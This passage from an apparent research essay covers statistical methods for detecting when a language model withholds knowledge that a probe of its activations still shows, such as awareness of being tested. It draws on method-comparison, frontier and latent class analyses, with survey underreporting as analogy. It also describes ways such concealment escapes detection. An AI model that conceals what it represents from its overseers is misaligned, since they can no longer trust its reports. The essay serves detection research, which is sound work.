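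Silveira and his co-authors also point out that two instruments don't necessarily agree just because most points fall between the limits, though people often read it that way. At least 75% of any set of numbers lies within two standard deviations of its average, so most points would fall between the limits even for two instruments whose readings were unrelated.

### Offset, slope and widening scatter

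A Bland-Altman plot can show three departures from plain noise around zero. *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* (2010) defines the standard terms for the first two. Fixed bias, or an offset, means that one method reads higher by a similar amount across the whole range. Proportional bias, or a slope, means that the two methods diverge progressively.

An offset here means that the report supports X less strongly than the readout does, by the same amount in every case. Subtracting the average difference removes the offset but, like matching the judges' cut-offs, also hides any withholding that weakens the report's support equally in every case.

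A slope means that either the probe's log-odds or the report's change more than the other's for the same change in evidence. If the probe's log-odds are always twice the report's, the two are close together on doubtful cases and far apart on clear ones. This can easily happen without concealment, because a probe trained on few examples may be badly overconfident. A model that became more evasive as its evidence for X grew stronger would also produce a slope.

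Widening scatter means that the differences vary more in one part of the range. The noise might be larger there, but the scatter will also be wider at high scores if a model withholds in only some of the cases where S is present. Suppose both judges would score a case at 3, and withholding lowers the report to 0. The difference rises from 0 to 3 and the mean falls from 3 to 1.5, so the point moves up and to the left. Withheld cases therefore tend to lie above the middle of the plot, away from the candid cases at its right-hand edge.

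An evaluator can estimate the offset and slope by fitting a line that predicts the report's score from the readout's. Ordinary least squares assumes that the predictor contains no error, but a readout does contain error. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the report and the readout each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both sets of scores then have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so least squares gives a slope of 4/5 = 0.8. An evaluator might conclude that the model understates its evidence by a fifth, even though both scores rise one for one with the true score.

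Deming regression allows for error in both variables. Let V_A and V_B be the variances of the report's and the readout's scores, C their covariance, and k the variance of the report's errors divided by that of the readout's. The slope is

β = [V_A − kV_B + √((V_A − kV_B)² + 4kC²)] / (2C)

With V_A = V_B = 5, C = 4 and k = 1, this gives the correct value, 8/8 = 1. According to *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* (1979), the error from ordinary least squares becomes significant once the noise in the predictor exceeds a fifth of the predictor's total standard deviation. In this example, the noise is 45% of the total.

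The method depends on k, however. If the report's noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, V_A rises to 8 and the right value of k is 4, which again gives a slope of 1. An evaluator who left k at 1 would get a slope of 1.44. Repeated measurements can estimate only the part of the error variances that comes from changes between runs. If a probe makes the same mistake on an item every time, repeats won't reveal it, even though k should account for it.

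The tilt of the Bland-Altman plot cannot replace this calculation because, as Silveira and his co-authors note, the plot tilts whenever one method is noisier than the other. If the readout's noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the report's has 1, with the same true scores as before, the differences rise by 0.29 for each unit increase in the mean. The readout then seems to give the strongest cases higher scores than the report does, though neither method has a proportional bias.

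### A hidden group inside the limits

Suppose an evaluator has removed any offset and slope, and the model withholds S in 5% of all cases. (If S is present in half of all cases, c is 10%.) In the other 95%, D averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the withheld cases, it averages 3 with the same standard deviation.

The average of all the differences is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Their variance is the noise variance plus the variance that comes from having two groups:

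1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 3² = 1.43

The standard deviation is therefore 1.19, and the limits of agreement are about −2.2 and 2.5. The readout's odds are usually between one-ninth and twelve times the report's odds.

The withheld cases widen the limits that are meant to detect them. Without these cases, the limits would be −1.96 and 1.96. About 54 cases in 1,000 fall outside the wider limits, close to the 50 expected from a normal distribution, so an evaluator who only counted outliers would notice nothing odd. But 41 of the 54 are above the upper limit and only 13 are below the lower one. About 35 of those 41 are withheld cases, and the other 15 withheld cases fall inside the limits.

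Skewness measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is 0 for any symmetric distribution. If a share p of the cases has a gap g, the average cubed distance is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)g³. Here that is 0.0475 × 0.9 × 27 = 1.15, and the skewness is about 0.68. For 1,000 normally distributed differences, the standard error of skewness is √(6/1000), or about 0.08, so 0.68 is well beyond what chance would produce.

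Heavier tails alone would not have this effect. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, uses a different mixture to contaminate a photograph. In one version, 5% of the values have ten times the usual variance but the same centre. Occasional large errors of this kind in D give almost the same limits as the hidden group does.

| | Noise only | 5% withheld, gap of 3 | 5% wild errors |
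|---|---|---|---|
| Average of D | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.96 to 1.96 | −2.2 to 2.5 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Cases above the upper limit, per 1,000 | 25 | 41 | 20 |
| Cases below the lower limit, per 1,000 | 25 | 13 | 20 |

The average in the withheld column is about four standard errors from zero, so it would also look significant. But a weak effect in every case would give the same average as a strong effect in a few cases, and only the shape of the distribution distinguishes the two.

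Skewness detects withholding well only when the gap is large and the model withholds in a minority of cases. Because the formula contains the cube of the gap g, reducing the gap from 3 to 2 lowers the skewness to 0.26, and a gap of 1 leaves 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,000 cases. The factor 1 − 2p can be more misleading. It makes the skewness zero when the model withholds in half of the cases and negative when it withholds in more than half, because the candid cases are then the unusual ones. An evaluator who tested a heavily censored model only on its censored subjects could therefore find skew in the wrong direction. Including many neutral questions keeps p small.

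### Noise and shortfall in economics

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure how efficiently firms produce. Bad weather or good luck can move a firm's output in either direction, but waste can only lower it. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, therefore split the deviation from a firm's best possible output into symmetric noise and a second part that has only one sign. In the terms used here,

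D = μ + v + u

where μ is an offset, v is noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and u is a shortfall in the report that is never below zero.

*Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) describes skewness as a common first check on such data. If the skew is in the wrong direction, the best-fitting model attributes all the variation to noise and none to the shortfall. *Goodness-of-fit tests for stochastic frontier models based on the characteristic function* (Meintanis and Papadimitriou, 2022) traces formal tests using the third moment to the 1980s and mentions tests from 1990 that require the noise to be symmetric but not necessarily normal. This weaker requirement suits log-odds, which can have long tails on both sides.

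Estimating the size of the shortfall requires a much stronger assumption about its shape. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, a bell curve folded over at zero. Fitting it to the 5% mixture by matching the variance and the third moment gives an average shortfall of 1.39 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, whereas the correct values are 0.15 and 1. The fit spreads a large gap in one case out of twenty over all the cases, which would make a mostly candid model look habitually evasive.

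The kind of withholding in the mixture is closer to a switch than to a smooth quantity, so the usual stochastic frontier models fit it poorly. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) examined this mismatch with a shortfall that takes only a few distinct values. An analyst who instead assumes the shortfall is exponentially distributed can get both the estimates and the ranking of firms badly wrong.

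One answer is to report how wrong the assumptions could be before a conclusion fails. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) relaxes the assumed distributions of the noise and the shortfall together, and traces the boundary at which the data no longer support a given conclusion about efficiency. Allowing the noise to depart further from its assumed distribution leaves less room for the shortfall to depart from its own. A claim that a model is withholding knowledge would be easier to assess if it came with such a boundary, because the noise in a probe's scores may well be somewhat skewed.

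The analogy is limited because an economist can call any one-sided shortfall inefficiency, whether it comes from laziness or old machinery, while the dispute about a language model is over what causes the shortfall.

### Skew without withholding

Bounded scores are probably the easiest way to produce a false alarm. Suppose the model states its confidence in whole percentages and never goes above 99%, while the probe's output can reach 99.97%. Both values mean near certainty, but in log-odds the stated confidence is 4.6 and the probe's output is 8.1. D is therefore 3.5, larger than the gap in the withheld cases above. If 5% of the cases are this clear, the differences will be about as skewed as in the mixture.

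The floor has the opposite effect. If the model's answer is 1% and the probe's is 0.03%, D is −3.5. A rare state may produce many such cases, which can cancel the skew from real withholding. Using the model's numerical preference between YES and NO avoids this bound. Otherwise, the evaluator should at least check whether the extreme differences come from cases where the model's answer or the probe's is at its limit.

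Ordinary errors can also run in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers, each against a list of ten points that the answer might contain. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its scores were too high by 0.46 points on average, and almost never too low. The errors were this one-sided even though the task was routine marking with nothing to conceal. They also clustered, with three of 13 questions accounting for 46 of the 85 mistakes.

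Poor calibration can produce almost exactly the same pattern as the hidden group. Suppose S is present in 5% of cases and the model is fully candid. The report's score averages 1.5 when S is present and −1.5 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The probe responds to the same evidence but doubles every score, so D equals the report's score. D therefore has two groups, with 95% and 5% of the cases, centred 3 apart, and its skewness is again 0.68. The report and the probe give different probabilities on identical evidence, so at least one of them must be badly calibrated.

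The plot distinguishes an overconfident probe from withheld knowledge. With the overconfident probe, every point lies on a single sloping line, and halving the probe's scores removes the differences. Withheld cases would stay off the line after any such rescaling. The evaluator should therefore correct the slope before calculating skewness, preferably using a line fitted to neutral questions, since withheld cases can shift the line if they are included in the fit.

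### Repeating each measurement

Whatever its direction, a single large difference might be a fluke. Let D_ij be the difference on run j of item i. It has three parts:

D_ij = μ + s_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average difference over all items, s_i is a stable gap that belongs to item i, and e_ij is random error that changes from run to run. Write σ_s² for the variance of the stable gaps and σ_e² for that of the random error. If the evaluator averages m runs of each item, the variance of the item averages is

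σ_s² + σ_e²/m

More runs shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first alone.

*Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual* (Bland and Altman, 2007) gives a medical example with 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients. The difference between the two methods had a variance of 0.171 across repeats on the same patient and 0.811 between patients. A single difference therefore has a variance of 0.98. Averaging five repeats reduces it to 0.85, but more repeats cannot bring it below 0.81, because the methods disagreed persistently about particular patients. Bland and Altman also cite a comparison that used 2,390 observations from seven patients, which gives a sample of only seven for estimating how disagreement varies between patients.

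In a language model, e_ij includes the randomness of sampling words. The stable gap s_i contains everything else about the item, such as a fact the model withholds, a subject on which it has learned something false, or a place name that happens to trigger the probe. If every run uses the same prompt, s_i also contains the effect of that prompt's wording. Paraphrasing the question makes the wording vary between runs, so its effect becomes part of e_ij and averaging can remove it.

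Zhu recommends paraphrasing a grader's instructions because repeated runs with the same wording can agree even when the scores are wrong. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on two runs, so a measure of agreement between them would have been 1.000. Varying the instructions is more informative, but a few versions are not enough for a precise estimate. In Zhu's simulations of a grader that always gave the same score under the same wording, estimates of its dependability from three wordings ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

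Adding paraphrases would not separate withholding from the other stable causes of disagreement. A censored Qwen model might deny the same event however the question is worded, and a probe that reacts to the name of a city will react in every paraphrase that keeps the name. In both cases s_i is large, and more paraphrases only make the estimate of it more precise.

Repetition is still worthwhile because it excludes random error and makes the hidden group stand out more. Suppose half of the noise variance in the earlier mixture is random and half comes from stable quirks. Averaging ten runs then reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.74 and raises the skewness from 0.68 to about 1.2. If the quirks are themselves skewed, however, averaging also makes their skew more visible.

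An evaluator who picks out the most extreme items should measure them again and discard the run used to select them, because their results in that run were probably extreme partly by luck. If random error and stable gaps are both normal with equal variances, and the average D is 0, an item with a D of 3 has an expected stable gap of only 1.5.

Some withholding may also occur in only some runs of an item, in which case it belongs to e_ij and averaging would dilute it. Subtracting one run of an item from another removes s_i, but it also removes the direction, because the difference between two draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. Three runs are enough to recover the direction. For example, D_i1 + D_i2 − 2D_i3 still cancels s_i, but it is skewed if the random errors are skewed. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) establishes the corresponding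 result for stochastic frontier models with a fixed effect for each firm, where a third period makes it possible to recover the direction of the shortfall from skewness.

### What a reliability coefficient measures

Evaluators often condense repeated or multi-part measurements into a single reliability coefficient. Zhu shows that this coefficient may depend little on the judge. One popular coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and its maximum is 1. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the true verdicts, which contain no errors.

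The KR-20 of 0.522 depends heavily on the test material, so it doesn't show that the model is mediocre. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 stayed at about 0.45. Correlation depends on the sample in the same way, as does kappa when a state is rare.

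Zhu suggests that if even some of the cases have labels, researchers also calculate the coefficient on the labels and report the two numbers side by side. The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates should be reported too, because they describe the judge directly. Without labels, the coefficient reflects both the judge and the cases, and their effects can't be separated.

### How much ten answers are worth

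If a model denies X ten times out of ten, its answers may not amount to ten separate pieces of evidence. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much such repeats add. They asked seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments to compare with human labels.

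Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by the same model on the same item, among items with the same true label. It is the share of the variance in verdicts that is stable, so it corresponds to σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²) in the model above. The number of independent verdicts that N repeats are worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On the 150 items split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ, so for the model with the lowest correlation under the standard prompt, even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to just under two independent verdicts. The models' own ratings of item difficulty explained little of this correlation. A linear probe gives the same output every time it receives the same activations, so its ρ is 1 and ten readings are equivalent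 to one.

Zhang and Martinez describe the repeats with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability of a yes, drawn from a beta distribution over values between 0 and 1, and its ten verdicts are independent given that probability. When ρ is 0, all items with the same true label share one probability. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every item gets either ten yeses or ten noes.

Correlation between a model's answers makes a run of denials much more likely. Suppose a candid model misses S 10% of the time when S is present. If its answers were independent, it would miss S ten times in a row in about one case in ten billion. With a ρ of 0.7, the beta-binomial model gives a probability of nearly 4%, or about one case in 27. In 500 cases with S present, an evaluator should therefore expect about 19 unanimous denials from a model that withholds nothing. These denials are systematic, but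 a mistaken belief would produce them as reliably as withholding would.

Ignoring the correlation also distorts estimates of how often a judge errs. Zhang and Martinez fitted latent class models, which infer each item's true state from the pattern of verdicts. The standard version assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent given its true state, so ten identical verdicts count as evidence that the judge is accurate. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set they tried, this version underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections), typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the value calculated from the human labels.

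The beta-binomial version did much better on the evenly split items, where 90% of those intervals contained the right value. It needs at least five verdicts per item, because it has to estimate ρ as well as the error rates. These numbers come from one family of grading questions, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that the same correlations hold for other tasks or for proprietary models. Their correction also works less well when the repeats are nearly identical. In simulations with ρ at 0.9, it underestimated a true total error rate of 25% by about 19 percentage points, and going from ten verdicts per item to twenty hardly helped.

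## Latent class models with a group of withheld cases

Zhang and Martinez could see how badly their latent class models did because people had labelled every item. An evaluator looking for withheld knowledge usually has no labels, so the latent class model has to estimate both the true states and the judges' error rates. It assumes that every case belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own verdict probabilities, and finds the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the observed verdicts. An obvious way to look for withholding is to add a group of cases in which S is present but the language model withholds it. But with only one report per case, the evaluator cannot determine the size of that group from the verdicts alone, no matter how many cases there are, and adding a second report helps only to a limited extent.

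### Five unknowns and three free cells

The simplest version has two classes, S present and S absent. Within each class the judges' errors are independent, as under symmetric noise, but a judge may now err more often in one direction than in the other. The chance that both judges show S is

P(A=1, B=1) = θab + (1 − θ)f_A f_B

The other three cells use 1 − a in place of a and 1 − f_A in place of f_A when the answer does not show S, and make the same substitutions in the readout's rates when the readout does not show S.

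The five unknowns are θ, a, b, f_A and f_B. The table has four cells, but their shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely. Many sets of values therefore fit the same table perfectly. Each row below reproduces the noise-only table from the first example, with 410 shared yeses, 90 disagreements in each direction and 410 shared noes.

| | θ | Report misses S | Report's false positives | Readout misses S | Readout's false positives |
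|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges err | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only the report errs | 50% | 18% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| No false positives | 61% | 18% | 0 | 18% | 0 |

The middle row shows the result of treating the readout as the truth. If both judges err 10% of the time, this makes the report's error rate look nearly twice as high as it is. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that medical researchers often make the same mistake when they treat an established test as definitive and so exaggerate the errors of a new one.

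### A second population

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different disease prevalence. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population's table adds three free cells but only one unknown, the prevalence in that population, which gives six free cells for six unknowns.

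The earlier example with S present in only 5% of 1,000 cases can serve as the second population. Its table had 50 shared yeses, 90 disagreements in each direction and 770 shared noes, so the readout and the report each showed S in 140 cases. If the readout were perfect, S would be present in 140 cases, and a report that was wrong 18% of the time would show S in about 270. The account with no false positives also fails to fit, because it predicts about 115 shared yeses instead of 50. Of the three rows, only the one in which both judges err fits both tables.

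A mirror image of the correct solution also fits the data. It swaps the two classes, so that S is absent wherever it was present and both judges are usually wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by requiring that the established test be better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits a model of this kind to the verdicts of language models, picks the solution that agrees with the majority vote. That rule would pick the wrong solution if most of the judges were reports from a model and those reports systematically contradicted what the model represented.

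Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

The method gave an estimated prevalence of 2.7% in the schools and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the observed rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is impressive, especially as the independence assumption looks doubtful here. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and the Tine are both skin tests. A language model's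 answer and a readout of its activations are also related, because they have a common origin.

For test awareness, the natural populations to compare would be audits and ordinary coding sessions, since a model should suspect a test much more often in audits. But it is hard to defend the assumption that error rates are equal in both populations, because an audit's dramatic scenarios may trigger more false alarms in the readout, and a model that conceals its suspicions might do so more often in an audit.

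### A third judge

Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of seven can vary freely. The model also has seven unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates per judge, so one population is enough to estimate them. With a fourth judge, there are 15 free frequencies and nine unknowns, and the six extra frequencies let the evaluator test whether the two-class model fits.

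The usual way to fit the model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the states and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each case a provisional probability that S is present, for example from the majority verdict.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels, and calculate the prevalence and each judge's error rates from them.
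3. Use the new rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that S is present in each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Walter and Irwig give an example of what the fitting does. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. All three said no for 1,513 men and yes for 34. Starting from the majority verdict gives a prevalence of 4.5% and miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. The final estimates were a prevalence of 5.4% and miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%.

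These changes affect how much a lone positive verdict counts. If only the first radiologist saw thickening, the man's chance of having it is 11% under the starting estimates and 27% under the final ones. If only the second radiologist saw it, the final chance is 6%, because that radiologist raised false alarms about three times as often. The miss rates are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because they depend only on the men with thickening, who probably numbered about 90 despite the large sample. An evaluator studying a rare state would face the same difficulty.

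### Adding the withheld class

To allow for withholding, divide the S-present cases into a candid class, with share 1 − c, and a withheld class, with share c. In the withheld class the report never shows S, but the readout still shows it with probability b. Among all S-present cases, the chance that both judges show S is

P(A=1, B=1 | S=1) = (1 − c) × ab + c × 0 × b = (1 − c)ab

The chance that only the report shows it is (1 − c)a(1 − b). The cases in which only the readout shows S include ordinary misses from the candid class as well as withheld cases:

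P(A=0, B=1 | S=1) = (1 − c)(1 − a)b + cb = [1 − (1 − c)a]b

If neither judge shows S, 1 − b replaces the final b. In all four expressions, c and a appear only in the product (1 − c)a, so a candid report with sensitivity (1 − c)a would produce the same table.

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, that sensitivity is 0.72. The table below assumes 1,000 cases with S present in half of them, a readout that is right 90% of the time, and a report with a 10% false-positive rate.

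| | Both show S | Only the report | Only the readout | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20% withheld** | | | | |
| S present, candid (400) | 324 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| S present, withheld (100) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| S absent (500) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | 329 | 81 | 171 | 419 |
| **Candid, sensitivity 0.72** | | | | |
| S present (500) | 324 | 36 | 126 | 14 |
| S absent (500) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
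| Total | 329 | 81 | 171 | 419 |

The model kept S back in 90 of the 171 readout-only cases if it withholds, and in none of them if it is candid but insensitive. No table of one report and one readout can distinguish these possibilities, and a larger sample would only measure the same four totals more precisely. Kappa could not distinguish the two models earlier for the same reason.

Adding readouts does not separate withholding from error. Two readouts and one report give the evaluator three measurements of each case, which is enough to estimate every parameter of the two-class model, but the report's estimated sensitivity will be 0.72 whether or not the model withholds. A hundred independent readouts would give the same estimate, as would adding a second population with the same c and error rates. These methods can establish that the report misses 28% of the cases where S is present, but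 not how much of that 28% is error and how much is withholding.

The derivation assumes that withholding is unrelated to the readout's errors. If the readout works less well on withheld cases, perhaps because the model processes a refusal differently, the answer and the readout will tend to miss S together. We can't detect this from a single two-by-two table either, because it has too few cells to estimate even the simpler model.

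An outside estimate of a would make it possible to calculate c. If the report's sensitivity is 0.9 on neutral questions, where the model has no reason to withhold, and 0.72 on sensitive ones, then c = 1 − 0.72/0.9 = 0.2. This assumes that the sensitive questions are otherwise equally easy to answer. If sensitivity on them would be only 0.8 without withholding, c falls to 0.1. Changing the model's reason to withhold while keeping the questions the same avoids that assumption.

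### Two reports withheld together

A second report can distinguish withholding from independent errors if the model withholds S from both reports or from neither. The two reports, with sensitivities a₁ and a₂, might be the model's answer and its written reasoning, or its answers in separate conversations. An insensitive but candid model will often miss S in one report and reveal it in the other, whereas a model that is withholding S will omit it from both.

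Covariance measures this tendency. In Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, it is the amount added to the independent prediction for each pair of matching verdicts and subtracted for each pair of conflicting ones. Both reports show S with probability (1 − c)a₁a₂, and each shows it separately with probability (1 − c)a₁ or (1 − c)a₂. Given that S is present, their covariance is therefore

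(1 − c)a₁a₂ − (1 − c)²a₁a₂ = a₁a₂c(1 − c)

It is zero if the model never withholds. With both sensitivities at 0.9 and c = 0.2, it is 0.81 × 0.16 = 0.13.

| Cases with S present | Both reports show S | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% withheld, sensitivities 0.9 | 64.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 20.8% |
| Candid, independent, sensitivities 0.72 | 51.8% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 7.8% |

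Each report still shows S in 72% of these cases under both hypotheses, but the share missing from both reports is 20.8% with withholding and 7.8% without it. The withheld share can be recovered from the top row:

1 − c = P(A₁=1 | S=1) × P(A₂=1 | S=1) / P(both | S=1) = 0.72² / 0.648 = 0.8

The evaluator does not know which cases have S, so readouts are still necessary. With two reports and one readout in a single population, there are eight unknowns but only seven free cells. Adding a second readout gives ten unknowns and 15 free cells. Alternatively, the evaluator can apply two reports and one readout to two populations, which gives nine unknowns and 14 free cells if c and the error rates are the same in both.

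These solutions require the readouts' errors to be independent of each other and of the reports' errors. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians rarely, if ever, consider this assumption valid. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) finds that without this assumption, verdicts from panels of language models generally support only a range of estimates.

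Even with perfect readouts, the covariance does not show why the reports fail together. Suppose a model is asked twice whether it knows the user's gender, takes this to mean whether the user has stated it, and sincerely answers no both times. If it misreads the question this way in 20% of S-present cases, the verdicts will match the top row exactly, with the misread share taking the place of c in the formula. Asking the second question very differently makes a shared misreading less likely, but the model may still have the same wrong idea of what the user wants.

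Uneven difficulty also makes reports fail together. In the withholding example, the correlation between the two reports, given that S is present, is 0.13 / (0.72 × 0.28), or about 0.64. Zhang and Martinez found correlations in this range for models that were marking answers and were presumably not withholding anything, so a dependence this strong is quite ordinary when a language model answers the same question twice.

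Some of this dependence may arise because S is a matter of degree. A model can suspect a test faintly or strongly, and each of its reports is more likely to omit a faint suspicion than a strong one. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem with borderline disease, which every clinician tends to miss. More data do not remove this problem. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when a panel of language models rates items whose hidden quality is continuous, a Dawid-Skene model converges on the closest approximation with separate classes, and the resulting loss remains however many items the panel rates.

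### Graduates who denied a bad grade three times

Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, studied a case in which every indicator was a self-report. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about bad grades and compared the answers with their transcripts. The first question was whether they had ever received a D or an F. The second was deliberately vague and used the phrase "unsatisfactory or failing grade", and the third was what their worst grade had been. According to the transcripts, 60% had received a D or an F.

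The researchers then fitted a two-class model to the answers without using the transcripts.

| Share of graduates with a D or F who denied it | Transcripts | Two-class model | Expected if 25% always deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F | 26.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Ever unsatisfactory or failing (vague) | 59.0% | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| Worst grade | 25.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

The two-class model correctly identified the vague question as the worst, but it made the other two look almost perfect. The last column shows a possible explanation. If 25% of the graduates with a bad grade denied it every time, and the model put them all in the class without a bad grade, the miss rates among the remaining 75% would be very close to the model's estimates.

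The estimated error rates also imply that about 45% of the graduates had a bad grade, which is three quarters of the true figure of 60%. Kreuter and colleagues report the estimate as about 55% and treat its closeness to the true figure as evidence for the method. But 55% doesn't fit their error rates, and it may be the estimated share of graduates without a bad grade.

The vague question probably led some people to answer no because they did not consider a D a failing grade. The two-class model could detect this because it affected one question much more than the others, but it would miss a cause that affected all three. Embarrassment is a plausible shared cause, particularly as few graduates invented a bad grade, but someone who had forgotten a D would also deny it three times. A readout independent of the shared cause would have revealed the missing group, but not whether its members had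 hidden the grade or forgotten it.

The survey also shows how a poor choice of populations can make Hui and Walter's method fail. The researchers had randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website. Bad grades were about equally common in the three groups, but graduates admitted them more readily online, so both of the method's assumptions failed. With these groups as the populations, the method estimated from the first two questions that the vague question missed no bad grades. Motive conditions would be equally unsuitable as populations for a language model, because they keep the items the same and are supposed to change how often the model withholds.

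### Abortion reports in a national survey

The National Survey of Family Growth, a US government survey, asks women about abortions twice in the same session. An interviewer asks first, and later the woman hears the questions through headphones and enters her answers on a computer, so that the interviewer doesn't learn them. In *Detecting underreporters of abortions and miscarriages*, Yan and Tourangeau (2022) analysed the answers that 11,278 women aged 15 to 44 gave between 2011 and 2015, counting abortions in the previous five years.

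| | Reported to the interviewer | Not reported to the interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on the computer | 422 | 273 |
| Not reported on the computer | 39 | 10,544 |

Among women whose two answers disagreed, seven reported an abortion only on the computer for every one who reported it only to the interviewer, as we would expect if embarrassment were the cause. The two-class model estimated that women who had had an abortion failed to report it 37% of the time to the interviewer and 8% of the time on the computer.

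Two answers from one population are not enough to estimate these rates, so Yan and Tourangeau used Hui and Walter's method with marital status as the grouping variable. The method assumes that abortion is more common in some marital groups than others, but that women in every group are equally likely to leave one out. They also included age, poverty, and race and ethnicity as predictors. A version with a third indicator, whether the woman had told the interviewer she had ever been pregnant, classified the women in much the same way.

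A much simpler calculation gives almost the same error rates. It assumes that no woman reports an abortion she did not have, and that leaving one out in the interview is independent of leaving it out on the computer. Of the 695 women who reported an abortion on the computer, 273 (39%) had not told the interviewer. Of the 461 who told the interviewer, 39 (8%) left it out on the computer. Under these assumptions, the percentages are the miss rates for the interview and the computer respectively, and only about 25 women concealed an abortion both times. When Yan and Tourangeau assigned each woman to her more probable class, the "had an abortion" class contained 734 women, exactly the number who had said yes at least once. The latent class model had identified no women who denied an abortion both times, although finding such women was the main reason for using it.

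Counts from abortion providers suggest that many more abortions went unreported than the two-class model implies. Lindberg, Kost and colleagues (2020), in *Abortion Reporting in the United States*, compared survey responses from the same years with a national census of providers. Women reported about 41% of the expected number of abortions to the interviewer and 76% on the computer, whereas the model implies 63% and 92%. The births they reported came to 106% of the official number, so the shortfall in abortions did not arise simply because the survey missed the relevant women.

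A group that denied abortions in both parts could explain much of this shortfall. Lowering 92% to 76% would require the group to include about 17% of the women who had had an abortion, and lowering 63% to 41% would require about 35%. No single share fits both comparisons, perhaps partly because the provider figures are for abortions and the latent class model's are for women. Yan and Tourangeau acknowledge that the model seems to underestimate concealment, and suggest that women may remember their first answer and try to stay consistent. *Latent class analysis of response inconsistencies across modes of data collection* had already found implausibly low error rates for most models fitted to two waves of the survey.

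The assumption about marital status may also be slightly wrong. In Lindberg and colleagues' data for 2006 to 2015, married women reported 34% of their abortions to the interviewer, while women who had never married reported 44%. The difference was within the margin of error, so it may not be real.

The gap between the interviewer and the computer also doesn't prove that stigma caused the omissions. Miscarriages carry less stigma, yet their estimated miss rates were 34% with the interviewer and 7% on the computer, almost the same as for abortions. *Effect of ACASI on Reporting of Abortion and Other Pregnancy Outcomes* (Lindberg and Scott, 2018) found that women reported even births more often on the computer. A difference between the two sets of questions, apart from privacy, probably contributed to the gap. One possible reason is that the interviewer asked for the outcome and date of every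 pregnancy, while the computer asked for totals over five years.

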